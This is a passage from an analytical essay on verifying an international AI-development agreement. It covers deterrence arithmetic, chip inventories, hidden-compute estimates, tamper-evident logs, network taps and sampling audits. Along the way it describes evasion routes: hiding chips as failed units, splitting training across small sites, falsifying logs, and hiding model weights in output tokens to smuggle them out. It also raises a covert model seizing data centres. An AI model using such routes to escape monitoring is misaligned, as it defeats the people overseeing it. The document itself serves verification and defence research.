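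The covert adversary is a less convincing model of a state that is about to win. Aumann and Lindell say that nobody puts avoiding detection above everything else. A government that has cared a great deal about its reputation for five years may care very little in the month when it expects its AI to make other countries' opinions irrelevant.

In their original scheme, the honest party could detect cheating but could not prove it to anyone else, as *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) explains. This weakness matters for international agreements. In 2012 the cryptographers Asharov and Orlandi extended the scheme so that the honest party could produce a proof that any third party could check. This raised $s$, the share of detections that lead to proof in the earlier formula. The AI equivalent would be a record that a state had signed and could not later disown.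 It could prove that somebody had altered a log, but it could not settle whether a new design counted as neuralese.

### Random inspections and the test-ban dispute of 1963

Game theorists have studied how to use scarce inspections since at least 1962, when Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation analysed the problem of an arms inspector who has fewer inspections than the other side has chances to cheat. Their main lesson is that an inspector should be unpredictable.

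Suppose a country has ten data centres and could hide a forbidden job in any one of them, and that a visit to the right one always finds it. If the inspector visits the same three every year, a cheater will use one of the other seven and the chance of detection is zero. A fixed schedule would deter cheating only if it covered all ten. If the inspector instead picks three at random and doesn't announce them, the chance of detection is 30%, which is above the 20% threshold and therefore enough to deter cheating.

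Choosing inspections at random achieves nothing if the host gets two weeks' notice and can erase the evidence in a day, unless the host has already handed over a fingerprint of its records that would expose a later change.

Inspections cost money and cause friction, so an inspector who decides each year whether to inspect will be tempted to skip inspections when the other side seems honest, and the other side will know this. Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector can do better by publicly committing to a rate of inspection. A treaty can make this commitment by fixing the number of visits while letting the inspector choose their time and place.

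In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Seismic instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Inspections would give assurance, but also opportunities to spy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reports that Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year on Soviet soil and Washington wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. They never concluded the comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

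The difference between three and seven inspections could decide whether a country is deterred from testing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose instruments recorded 20 ambiguous tremors a year, one of which was a secret test. Seven random inspections would have a 35% chance of finding it, and three would have a 15% chance. With a threshold of 20%, seven would deter a test and three would not. But if better instruments cut the ambiguous tremors to 12, three inspections would have a 25% chance and be enough. Three would also be enough with 20 tremors if the penalty were 900 instead of 400, because the threshold would then be 10%.

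A seismologist could estimate the number of tremors, but not how much Moscow would gain from a secret test or how much exposure would hurt it. Daley similarly says that each government's number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. The negotiators of an AI agreement would have to make the same judgement. If they failed to settle it, the history suggests they might sign a treaty that covers only the practices that are easy to check.

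### False alarms and deniable breaches

Automated checks on AI jobs would produce many more ambiguous signals than earthquakes did. Suppose software checks one million jobs, one of which is a breach. If it flags the breach and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, so any particular alarm has about a 0.1% chance of being real. The *System overview* draft expects millions of jobs to be screened every day, even if inspectors sample only a small fraction of them.

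A stricter standard for raising an alarm would reduce the number of false alarms, but it might miss the breach. Following the first check with more careful ones is usually better. The table assumes that each further check clears 99% of the false alarms and never clears a real breach.

| After | False alarms left | Real breaches left | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The automated check | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
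| A second check | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| A third check | 0.1 | 1 | 91% |

The improvement depends on the checks failing for different reasons. If the same software bug causes a false alarm and then makes the second check confirm it, the second check adds nothing.

Negotiators could agree on a procedure for staged disclosure, in which a party reveals more about a suspicious job only if the previous step failed to explain it. A computer might first repeat the job and compare the results. If they did not match, the owner would open the job's records inside a sealed facility that released only a verdict. In the few remaining cases, inspectors would examine the hardware and question the engineers. Most honest parties would then reveal very little.

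With a million jobs a day, however, about ten false alarms would reach the last of these steps every day, based on the figures in the table. That is far too many for visits and interviews, so the parties would need a first check with a much lower error rate. The draft proposes that they test the whole system before using it, to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them.

Without an agreed procedure for handling mismatches, a cheater can blame a violation on a technical fault. A record that fails to match its fingerprint might result from a secret job, a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in a chip's memory, or a mistake in the checking software. A state that expects others to accept "malfunction" as an excuse has a low $s$ in the formula. Treating every mismatch as a deliberate violation would also destroy the agreement. The draft warns about acting on ambiguous technical evidence,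 citing the mistaken belief before the Iraq war that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

False accusations also weaken deterrence directly, because they make honesty less safe. If a party that keeps the rules still has a probability $f$ of suffering the penalty by mistake, it has less to lose by cheating, and the condition becomes

$$d > \frac{G + fL}{G+L}$$

With a 10% chance of a wrongful penalty, the threshold in the example rises from 20% to 28%.

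The draft says that the investigation has to end in a finding of either error or malice, but it leaves the design of that procedure as an open question for readers. A guilty party will delay each step, so missing a deadline has to count as a breach, as it would in accident reporting. An investigation that takes weeks is also useless against a three-day training run, so the parties could suspend the suspicious job while they investigate. A needless suspension would be a much smaller mistake than a needless sanction, because an honest developer would lose only some computing time.

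More disclosure also has drawbacks. Daley argues that fixing one problem in AI verification tends to make another worse. Access that gives assurance also exposes secrets, but restricting it leaves doubt about compliance. Better analysis by AI finds more breaches, but it also lets inspectors infer more of what they were not meant to learn. Domestic opponents of an agreement can point to any remaining doubt and demand still more access.

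### Who decides that somebody cheated

After an investigation, somebody has to declare that a breach occurred. If each state decides for itself, an accused state can dismiss the finding as hostile propaganda. If the United States and China decide jointly, each can block a finding against itself. Daley imagines a jointly run technical secretariat that compares reports of chip use with chip inventories and asks for access when something looks wrong. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. This secretariat could establish facts that both sides respected, but it would still need a way to settle disagreements among its members.

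Plan A leaves this largely to bargaining. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* examines an episode in the story in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after release. American regulators want to ban the technique, Chinese regulators think it is fine, and the dispute reaches the two presidents. They threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban on both countries. In general, nations in the story ban what a majority of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

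The critic replies that states sign agreements to limit this sort of bargaining. The World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes, for example, is supposed to produce different outcomes than power alone would. The critic also doubts that the omission is an accident. A procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

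A Plan A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought its choice was best. The co-author argued that open research and the threat to computing capacity would improve on the present situation even if nations had to work things out case by case, and said the team would gladly adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one. This is a reasonable argument that the plan is better than no deal, but it does less to show that a cheater would expect a penalty. The episode in the story is about whether to ban something new, but a government accused of breaking an existing ban would have the same chance to bargain, and the more influence it had, the smaller the loss it would expect.

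### Penalties that a rival would believe in

Plan A's main penalty is mutually assured compute destruction. As Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. If China detected a breach, it would stop the messages and destroy the data centres. China's data centres would be in Canada, under the same threat from the United States.

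The accuser would also suffer heavily, since the other side could retaliate in kind. Suppose that destruction would do the accuser 300 units of harm and avert 400 if the breach was real. The accuser should then act only if it is more than 75% sure, a level it would reach in the table above only after the third check. A milder penalty that did the accuser 10 units of harm and averted 200 would make sense if the accuser was more than 5% sure, which it would be after the second check.

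If a potential cheater expects only one detection in four to lead to a penalty of 400, the threshold rises from 20% to 80%. If it instead expects a penalty of 150 after every detection, the threshold is 40%, so the smaller penalty would deter better.

In the formula, a harsh enough penalty can make up for its low credibility. If destruction meant a loss of 10,000 for the cheater, a 5% chance that detection led to it would bring the threshold back to about 20%. But a 1% risk of destruction by mistake would then give an honest party an expected loss of 100, as much as it could have gained by cheating. Few governments would accept such a risk for an agreement they intended to keep.

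Nuclear deterrence partly addresses the problem of mistakes because, as the critical essay points out, radar stations can detect a launch and each side knows the other can. Dangerous AI development has no equivalent signal. The nearest thing would be consensus among a panel of experts who often disagree. The essay adds that a state might trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety, because a country that depended less on AI chips than its rival would lose less if both lost theirs, and might gain an advantage.

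In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman fears that vulnerable data centres would invite attack during a false alarm. A country can absorb a nuclear strike and still retaliate with weapons hidden at sea, so it can wait for better information. The owner of data centres within a rival's reach lacks that security and might feel pressure to act before losing them. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections, reversible concessions, third-party dispute resolution and a notice period for withdrawal.

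Smaller penalties could include suspending the offender's jobs, stopping its chip deliveries or lowering the amount of compute it may use. The injured party could also claim the right to use the banned practice itself. This threat is credible because carrying it out would benefit the injured party. But if the ban is a safety rule, two developers would then be using a dangerous practice instead of one.

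### The chance that the agreement fails anyway

Much of what a cheater would lose is the benefit of the agreement itself, including its rivals' restraint and its share of the gains from cooperation. It has less to lose if the agreement is unlikely to last. In the AI Futures Project's story, governments carry out the plan "imperfectly and only in the nick of time", but the group's own forecast is less hopeful. Friedman reports that it estimates a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

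The figure comes from a supplement in which one of the plan's authors considers how a deal might decline. It is a judgement about an arrangement that has never existed, so nobody can test it against similar cases. Many of the failures the group imagines would not involve secrecy and could happen even if monitoring worked perfectly. Regulators might defer too much to the companies they oversee, officials might approve a risky system because they want it to succeed, or a leader might openly push ahead and dare the others to respond.

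Putting the estimate into the deterrence formula raises the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. A 48% chance of failure over ten years is about 6.3% a year if the risk is constant. Suppose membership is worth 40 a year, a party caught cheating loses ten years of it, and failure would end the benefits. A party that was sure the agreement would last would count the loss as 400. One that accepted the group's estimate would count it as about 303, and the chance of detection needed to deter it would rise from 20% to about 25%. If each party also believes the others have made this calculation, it has more reason to suspect them of cheating, which raises the threshold again.

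## Chips outside the logs: how large a covert project could be

Random inspections and public logs can deter cheating only on declared chips. A government that fears both could hide other chips and train a forbidden model on them. The threat to an agreement depends on how many chips it could hide and how much it could do with them before somebody found them.

Chips differ greatly in computing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100. A newer chip may count as several, so a hidden stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents could consist of far fewer physical chips.

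### Counting chips from the factory onward

Chips are easiest to count at the factory. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, auditors in the factories would check that every new chip went to a licensed data centre open to the other side's inspectors.

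This control would weaken if advanced chipmaking spread, because auditors would have to watch more factories, some of them in the country they suspected. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan quotes a press report that engineers in Shenzhen completed a prototype of the most advanced kind of lithography machine in 2025, and that the Chinese government wants it to produce working chips by 2028.

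Chips sold before an agreement are harder to find. A manufacturer's records name the first buyer, who may have resold the chips. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, notes that US rules already require exporters to trace the final users of their chips. It also notes that enforcement gaps remain, particularly where chips pass through intermediaries. Its examples include Chinese university contracts with purposes as ordinary as a smart classroom. One of the universities has also supplied a design institute belonging to a state-owned shipbuilder and defence manufacturer.

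Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can evade controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of US export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, less than half the median estimate.

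Many of these smuggled chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres, whose owners hid the purchase from the US government but didn't hide the data centre itself. China could declare the chips if it joined an agreement in good faith, but if it planned to cheat, they would be a convenient start for a secret stock, because the manufacturer's records don't show who owns them now.

Inspectors could also estimate the number of hidden chips by subtracting declared and scrapped chips from the total ever made. But a small error in that total can be larger than the hidden stock. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected its count of the world's AI chips because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from a residual category. The mistake had inflated the total by about a million H100-equivalents, ten times the size of a hidden stock of 100,000. The inflation was 5%, which implies a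 world stock of around 20 million.

Outsiders have only indirect evidence of who owns AI chips. Epoch AI (2026) infers who owns Nvidia's chips from company disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending, and it assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers as a group. Auditors with serial numbers could track chips much more accurately, but they would still have to account for chips that fail. If 2% of 200 million chips failed every year, auditors would remove four million from their records, and a party could hide 100,000 working chips among them by reporting that those had failed too. Inspectors would need to see each failed chip before removing it from the records.

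*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, discusses two ways to keep track of chips after a party has declared them. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure that none leave. This could start immediately if the host let them in. Alternatively, a mechanism on the chip could prove its location remotely. In one version, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of four milliseconds or less puts the chip within 600 kilometres of the server. This shows that the chip has not gone to another continent, but not which building it is in.

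Neither method finds a chip that nobody declared. For those, inspectors have to search for the place where the chips are running.

### Buildings, heat, power and people

xAI opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024. The company installed 100,000 H100s in a disused appliance factory and had them working in 122 days. Because the factory was already there, overhead images of its roof would have revealed little.

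The equipment outside revealed more. In the spring of 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, photographed 35 gas turbines on the site from the air, although xAI had applied for a permit for only 15. The mayor of Memphis said that 15 were running, but thermal images then showed 33 giving off heat. Outsiders were able to disprove an official statement with a camera, but they already knew where the site was. Searching a whole country for an unknown site is much harder, particularly if the builder tries to disguise it.

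Power use narrows the search for hidden chips. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling equipment draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 100,000 American homes. A grid operator would notice such a load, but the operator might work for the government hiding the project. The load also wouldn't be proof of a covert project, because aluminium smelters and ordinary data centres can use as much power.

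Plan A describes a hypothetical covert Chinese project with a data centre under a hydroelectric dam. This location makes sense because a dam can supply power without using the public grid, and the river can carry away the heat. A project with 500,000 H100s would draw about 700 megawatts. Nearly all of that would become heat, but it would warm a river flowing at 5,000 cubic metres a second by only about 0.03°C. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same computing capacity would produce less heat.

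The people involved in a covert project may be harder to hide than the heat it produces. Any of the engineers, builders, suppliers and guards it needs might talk or leave a trace that a foreign intelligence service could follow. If 500 people know about the project and each has a 0.1% chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 39% in the first year and over 99% within ten years.

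Those numbers assume that the 500 act independently, which a government would work hard to prevent by choosing loyal staff, isolating them and threatening their families. Whistleblower protections, which the United Nations brief lists as a verification method, may do little for someone who can't leave the country. Daniel Kokotajlo, in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, recalls that the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project while it was America's wartime ally. Such discoveries are encouraging, but they are a biased sample because historians can't count the secret projects that nobody discovered.

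### The arithmetic of coverage

Suppose the world has $N$ chips and the parties want to rule out a hidden stock of $h$ or more. The share that they have to account for is

$$c = 1 - \frac{h}{N}$$

To rule out 100,000 hidden chips when the world has 10 million, verifiers need 99% coverage. When the world has 200 million, about the number Plan A projects for the start of 2029, they need 99.95%. If coverage stayed at 99% as the stock grew to that size, as many as two million chips could be unaccounted for.

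The AI Futures Project estimates that the parties could trace 98.5% of existing chips. This assumes that they could use the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to find the chips outside the giant data centres. Kokotajlo says in the interview that about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. Both estimates come from the same group, so the second does little to confirm the first.

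With a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, the untraced 1.5% would be 300,000. The median smuggling estimate is more than twice that, so to trace 98.5% of the stock, the parties would have to find most of the smuggled chips and nearly all the others. They might manage this if both governments cooperated. But the range of smuggling estimates is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, more than 6% of the world stock, so a figure as exact as 98.5% looks optimistic, at least on present records.

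The untraced chips would not all belong to one cheater. The plan's central estimate is that a competent Chinese project would divert about 0.5% of world compute, with an 80% chance of between 0.1% and 1.4%. This assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently, and that the United States finds no unambiguous evidence of the breach. If the world has 200 million H100-equivalents, the central estimate is one million of them, and the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million.

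An earlier start or a careless American government would presumably raise these numbers. Much of the work that determines coverage would have to come before any agreement, because inspectors who arrive in 2029 can't go back and record where a chip went in 2026.

### Smaller projects and scattered ones

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a dangerous project needs. If the compute required for a particular model halved every year, a run that needed 100,000 chips would need only 12,500 three years later to finish in the same time. With 200 million chips in the world, coverage would have to rise from 99.95% to about 99.994% to rule out such a run, and no plausible census of chips is that accurate.

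The most worrying version of this problem is a sudden leap in efficiency. By a common rough estimate, the human brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second. Half a million H100s, each sustaining $4 \times 10^{14}$, would match 200,000 brains. With a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's, even a badly depleted covert project would have plenty of compute. One critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan expects researchers to find and publish such an algorithm if they can communicate freely, and wants restrictions on spreading new ideas as well as on data centres. Another reader thinks that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, a small project would benefit much less from it.

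The plan's answer is that large leaps that work on far less compute than the leading projects use have been rare. The historical record supports this, but it comes from a period when human researchers did most of the work. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog raises the possibility that analogue hardware could run today's leading models on about 20 watts if laboratory examples scale up. An inventory of conventional chips would miss such hardware, but this is a forecast about technology that nobody has yet built at scale.

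A cheater can also divide its chips among several sites. Training normally requires very fast connections because the chips have to combine their changes to the weights at every step. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while and then send a compressed summary of the changes. One team used this approach to train Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. The team trained 20 copies, which exchanged updates every 30 steps, and compressed the updates by a factor of 146.

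A full update for a model with a trillion weights would be four terabytes at four bytes per weight, and the same compression would reduce it to about 27 gigabytes. A site with a ten-gigabit-per-second line could send that in about 22 seconds, and receiving the updates from 19 other sites would take about seven minutes. If the 30 steps took five minutes, the exchange would more than double the length of the run, but faster lines or less frequent updates would reduce the delay.

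If 100,000 H100s were spread over 20 sites, each site would need about seven megawatts, which is ordinary for a factory or a commercial data centre. Satellite images and power records would be much less useful. But every site would need its own staff and cover story, and the regular traffic between sites might attract attention. Covenant-72B is also far smaller than a frontier model, so it does not show how much efficiency a frontier run would lose if it were distributed. For now, distributed training is a reason to doubt that a country with no large suspicious building has no covert project, but it does not make every spare chip in the country equally dangerous.

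### How long a covert project would take

Half a million hidden chips would be a serious breach of an agreement's rules. They could finish a training run of $1.0 \times 10^{27}$ operations in about 58 days. If a model trained with that much compute were dangerous in itself, a party could build one before most inspectors had settled their disputes over access.

The AI Futures Project's case for tolerating some hidden chips is about a different danger, that of a covert project overtaking everyone else. A reader asked why a covert project that started when the pause took hold in 2030 would need until about 2044 to do what the reader counted as one year of work. The group replied that the project in this branch of the story has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, around half of them used for AI research and development.

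The covert project therefore has one two-hundredth of the compute that the open race would have devoted to research. If progress were proportional to compute, a year's work would take 200 years. The group's answer implies a much gentler slowdown. As a rough approximation, suppose that the speed of progress varies with the square root of compute. With $H$ hidden H100-equivalents, a year of the open race would then take

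$$t = \sqrt{\frac{100\text{ million}}{H}} \text{ years}$$

If $H$ is 500,000, this gives about 14 years, close to the date in the story. The group's own model is more complex, but the approximation shows how much the conclusion depends on the size of the hidden stock.

| Hidden share of world compute | H100-equivalents | Time to do one year of the open race's work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 22 years |
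| 0.25% | 500,000 | 14 years |
| 0.5% | 1,000,000 | 10 years |
| 1.4% | 2,800,000 | 6 years |

The project in the story is half the size of the group's central estimate for a competent diversion. A covert project of the central size would finish at about the time the agreement was due to end, and one at the top of the range would finish years before then. The exponent matters just as much. If progress varied with the 0.4 power of compute instead of the square root, the project with 500,000 chips would need about eight years. The project would also move faster if it could copy algorithms from the published research.

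A slow covert project has more time to go wrong, which favours the plan. A commenter critical of the plan, who would prefer to dismantle the chip industry, thinks most AI chips break after about five years of use. That may be too pessimistic, but even if only 10% failed each year, a stock of 500,000 would fall to about 174,000 in a decade unless the cheater could find replacements. The same commenter puts the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70% in a world that had destroyed its chipmaking equipment and was paying close attention. The plan expresses great confidence that, in its story, lie detectors and better monitoring would have ruled out a covert project by 2040, but this relies on inventions that do not yet exist. With less confidence, it judges that somebody would very likely detect a project as large as the one in its story even without such technology.

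Another participant suggests that the hidden stock might shrink for social reasons. Officials change, hiding chips becomes more shameful as a norm against it develops, and an owner may be tempted to sell to a government buy-back scheme. An agreement could encourage such sales by offering good prices and requiring little explanation from sellers in its first year.

As legal compute grows, 100,000 missing chips become a smaller fraction of the total, which makes them harder to notice in an inventory but also less useful for overtaking the rest of the world. Kokotajlo argues that a covert project of that size would confer little strategic advantage under Plan A, but might confer a lot in a world that had shut down AI development. His argument applies to the threat of a rival pulling ahead, but not to the threat of a model that would be dangerous no matter how many better ones existed.

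A covert project might also use monitored chips. In reinforcement learning, a cheater could use them to generate large numbers of attempts at tasks, which would look like ordinary inference, and use hidden chips for the much smaller job of adjusting the weights. Or it could develop a better model in secret and then seize monitored data centres to run it. A critic of Plan A raises this second possibility and adds that the plan would leave the world full of chips and robots for such a model to use. Either strategy would let a covert project achieve more than the table suggests, though the first would require disguising work on chips that the agreement covered.

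The plan puts the overall risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or gets on track to do so, at about 20%. Its story gives a covert project a chance of success of under 10%. The two estimates are compatible because the lower one covers a single project of a particular size that must stay hidden and win, while the higher one also counts projects that are still on their way. A 20% risk is high for a plan meant to make an agreement safe to sign. The plan accepts it on the view that an open race would be worse, and readers who doubt that will not find the estimate reassuring.

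### What published logs do about hidden chips

Publishing the logs of monitored chips mainly restricts where a cheater can work. It does not expose a run on chips outside the logs. A party with 20 million monitored chips would finish a run of $1.0 \times 10^{27}$ operations in about a day and a half if it could use them all undetected. If public scrutiny forced it onto 500,000 hidden chips, the same run would take nearly two months, and each later run would also take 40 times as long. The cheater would also have to build a secret site, keep it supplied and trust the people in it.

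The logs can also provide some leads. If each log lists the serial numbers of the chips it covers, a chip that appears in sales records but in no log needs an explanation. Researchers who stop publishing can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. If nearly all frontier research were public, outside analysts might notice that a group of well-known engineers had stopped appearing in the records, though a careful government would hide this by having them keep publishing routine work.

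Forcing a cheater to use hidden chips helps even if nobody finds them, because the breach becomes slower and more expensive. This benefit disappears if the cheater can use its monitored data centres instead and falsify the records of what they ran.

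## Whether the logs tell the truth

A party that does forbidden work on monitored chips can leave the work out of its log or record it as something else. A truthful log must therefore be complete, with an entry for every job, and accurate, with each entry matching what the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between checking the computing a party declares and ruling out computing it does not declare.

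A data centre that ran 1,000 jobs could publish an incomplete log by omitting one, or an inaccurate log by describing a banned experiment as a routine one. Nobody can reliably find either fault just by reading the log. A loss curve is a column of numbers that anybody could type. Readers might notice a clumsy forgery, such as a log of a run that finished faster than its chips allowed, but a government with frontier AI could avoid such mistakes. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from the chips and cables.

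### Fixing a record early

An owner who keeps the only copy of a log can edit it before an inspection. A commitment prevents this. The owner runs each record through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of digits, and immediately gives the string to the verifier. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can find another file that produces the original string. If each new hash also covers the previous hash, the owner cannot remove an entry from the middle of the log without being detected.

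The commitment has to come before the verifier chooses what to check. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing training done by a hired provider, the provider commits to its saved checkpoints before the protocol selects which stretches of training to inspect, so it can't repair the selected stretches.

A commitment shows that a record has not changed, but the record may have been false from the start. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a chained ledger linking training data to the finished model, but acknowledges that its checks do not show whether the owner carried out the training correctly. The verifier needs fingerprints of something the owner did not write, and the traffic on the data centre's cables is a good candidate.

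### From the cable to the verdict

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the working draft that treats rival states as covert adversaries, follows a single request to an AI model through such a system:

1. A network tap sits on the cable between a group of AI servers and the outside world. It copies everything that passes, including the request, the model's answer, file transfers and engineers' commands, without interpreting any of it.
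2. The tap hashes this traffic in small bundles and sends the hashes to the verifier at once. Both sides note when they arrive.
3. The owner keeps the contents and writes an index of which hashes belong to which job.
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and demands the contents behind them.
5. The owner feeds those contents into a sealed facility inside its own data centre. Computers there compare the contents with the hashes, repeat the computation using the declared model and settings, and screen the job against the rules.
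6. If the computers agree, a short answer in a format fixed beforehand leaves the facility. Normally it confirms only that the selected hashes raised no problem.

An owner that cannot produce contents matching a hash fails the challenge outright. A re-run that gives a different result is more ambiguous and would lead to the staged investigation described earlier. If the facility's computers produce different answers, they release none, and the parties have to investigate.

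Under total research transparency, anyone could hash a published log and compare the result with the commitment its owner had handed over earlier. But model weights and customers' conversations would stay secret, and nobody can repeat a training step without the weights. The public would still depend on the sealed facility to learn whether a frontier run had happened as described.

### Checking without trusting the other side's chips

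The owner has reason to fear that the verifier's tap is a spying device, and the verifier has reason to fear that the owner's equipment forges hashes. A chip that both trusted would solve the problem, but nobody knows how to prove that a complex chip is free of sabotage. According to the draft, researchers have demonstrated sabotage that changes only the chemical treatment of the silicon, not the circuits or their layout. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

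In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) use optical splitters instead of such a chip. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one comes out of both. It contains no logic, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. A splitter on the tap's output gives the owner a copy of everything the verifier receives. The owner hashes its own copy of the traffic and compares the result with the tap's output to see whether the tap has sent anything extra. The owner's equipment also re-sends the hashes on a fixed schedule, so that the tap cannot signal through their timing. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that this equipment changed nothing.

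The hashes could reveal secrets. If each hash covered a single token of a model's answer, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues recommend hashing at least ten tokens or about 100 network packets together, which leaves far too many possibilities to try.

The sealed facility needs at least three small computers from different supply chains, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. These computers can pass the heavy work of the re-run to ordinary AI chips that nobody trusts, as long as those chips receive the inputs but not the result the owner claimed. Without that result, a sabotaged chip cannot fake a match.

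### Why guards and inspections remain

All of this assumes that information enters and leaves the servers only through tapped cables. An extra cable or a hidden radio transmitter would defeat the system, so somebody has to control who enters the building, watch which devices they touch and inspect the wiring at random. The draft also calls for sensors to detect suspicious radio signals and sounds. According to the draft, this physical monitoring will remain necessary for the foreseeable future, because seals and other ways of revealing tampering are not enough against a state.

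According to the draft, limiting leaks to less than about a kilobit per second is much more achievable than preventing them entirely. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to escape. But a page of text describing a new training recipe is only about 24 kilobits and would escape in less than half a minute. The system is therefore much better at keeping a forbidden model inside a data centre than at containing an idea that somebody discovered there.

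A model's answers can carry far more hidden information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an owner could hide about 0.1 bits in each token of output if re-runs tolerate small numerical differences. For 200,000 chips serving customers at full speed, that is about 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Preventing this requires re-runs that match the original output exactly.

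### What a random sample can find

The formula for sampling grader inputs also applies to log records. If a share $f$ of the records is false and the verifier checks $k$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is $1 - (1-f)^k$. With $f$ at 1% and $k$ at 300, that is about 95%. The total number of records hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks work about as well for a billion records as for a million. A verifier with modest resources can therefore audit a very large fleet of chips, but the number of checks it needs rises steeply as the false share shrinks.

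| Share of records that are false | 300 checks | 3,000 checks | 30,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| None, because the job has no record | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The value of $f$ depends on what the verifier counts. The party in the previous section, with 20 million monitored chips, could finish a run of $1.0 \times 10^{27}$ operations in about a day and a half, or 0.4% of its computing for the year. If the verifier samples stretches of chip time, about 750 checks have a 95% chance of including that run. If it samples log entries instead, and the run is one entry among ten million, 750 checks have less than a 0.01% chance. The verifier should therefore sample by chip time.

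Even then, finding a forbidden experiment a thousand times smaller with the same confidence would take about 750,000 checks. Random re-runs would therefore seldom catch a single breach that used little compute. The formula also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If re-runs missed half of the false records they tested, the verifier would need about twice as many checks.

Sampling from a log cannot find a job that is not in it. The taps help because the verifier samples from hashes it has already received, not from the owner's list of jobs, so traffic that the owner cannot explain would reveal an unrecorded job. But if a job sends nothing over a tapped cable, the verifier has to use compute accounting, described earlier, to check whether the chips had enough unexplained time for a violation.

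This requires very precise accounting. The party with 20 million chips can perform about $2.5 \times 10^{29}$ operations a year. If confirmed jobs account for 98% of that, the other 2% is enough for five runs of $1.0 \times 10^{27}$ operations. To rule out even one such run, confirmed jobs would have to account for more than 99.6%. Chips also sit idle, break down and wait for data, and an owner could hide computing time by claiming that its declared jobs ran less efficiently than they did. Baker and colleagues list estimating how efficiently a given job should run as an open research challenge.

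*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests physically limiting the connections between groups of chips, which would depend less on what each party reports. The chips in a group of 128, for example, could have fast connections to each other but only a slow link to the outside. That link could carry text answers but not the constant exchange of weight changes that a large training run requires. The limit would suit data centres that a party had declared to be for inference only. It would become less effective as compression improved, and the methods behind Covenant-72B have already cut the traffic that distributed training needs.

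### Re-running a training job

Checking a training run by repeating parts of it is an older idea than these taps. *SciCheck* (2026) describes the basic method, called proof of learning. The trainer saves checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier repeats the training between some checkpoints to see whether it gets the same result. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies a similar idea to rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the developer would later have to show inspectors which training run had produced them.

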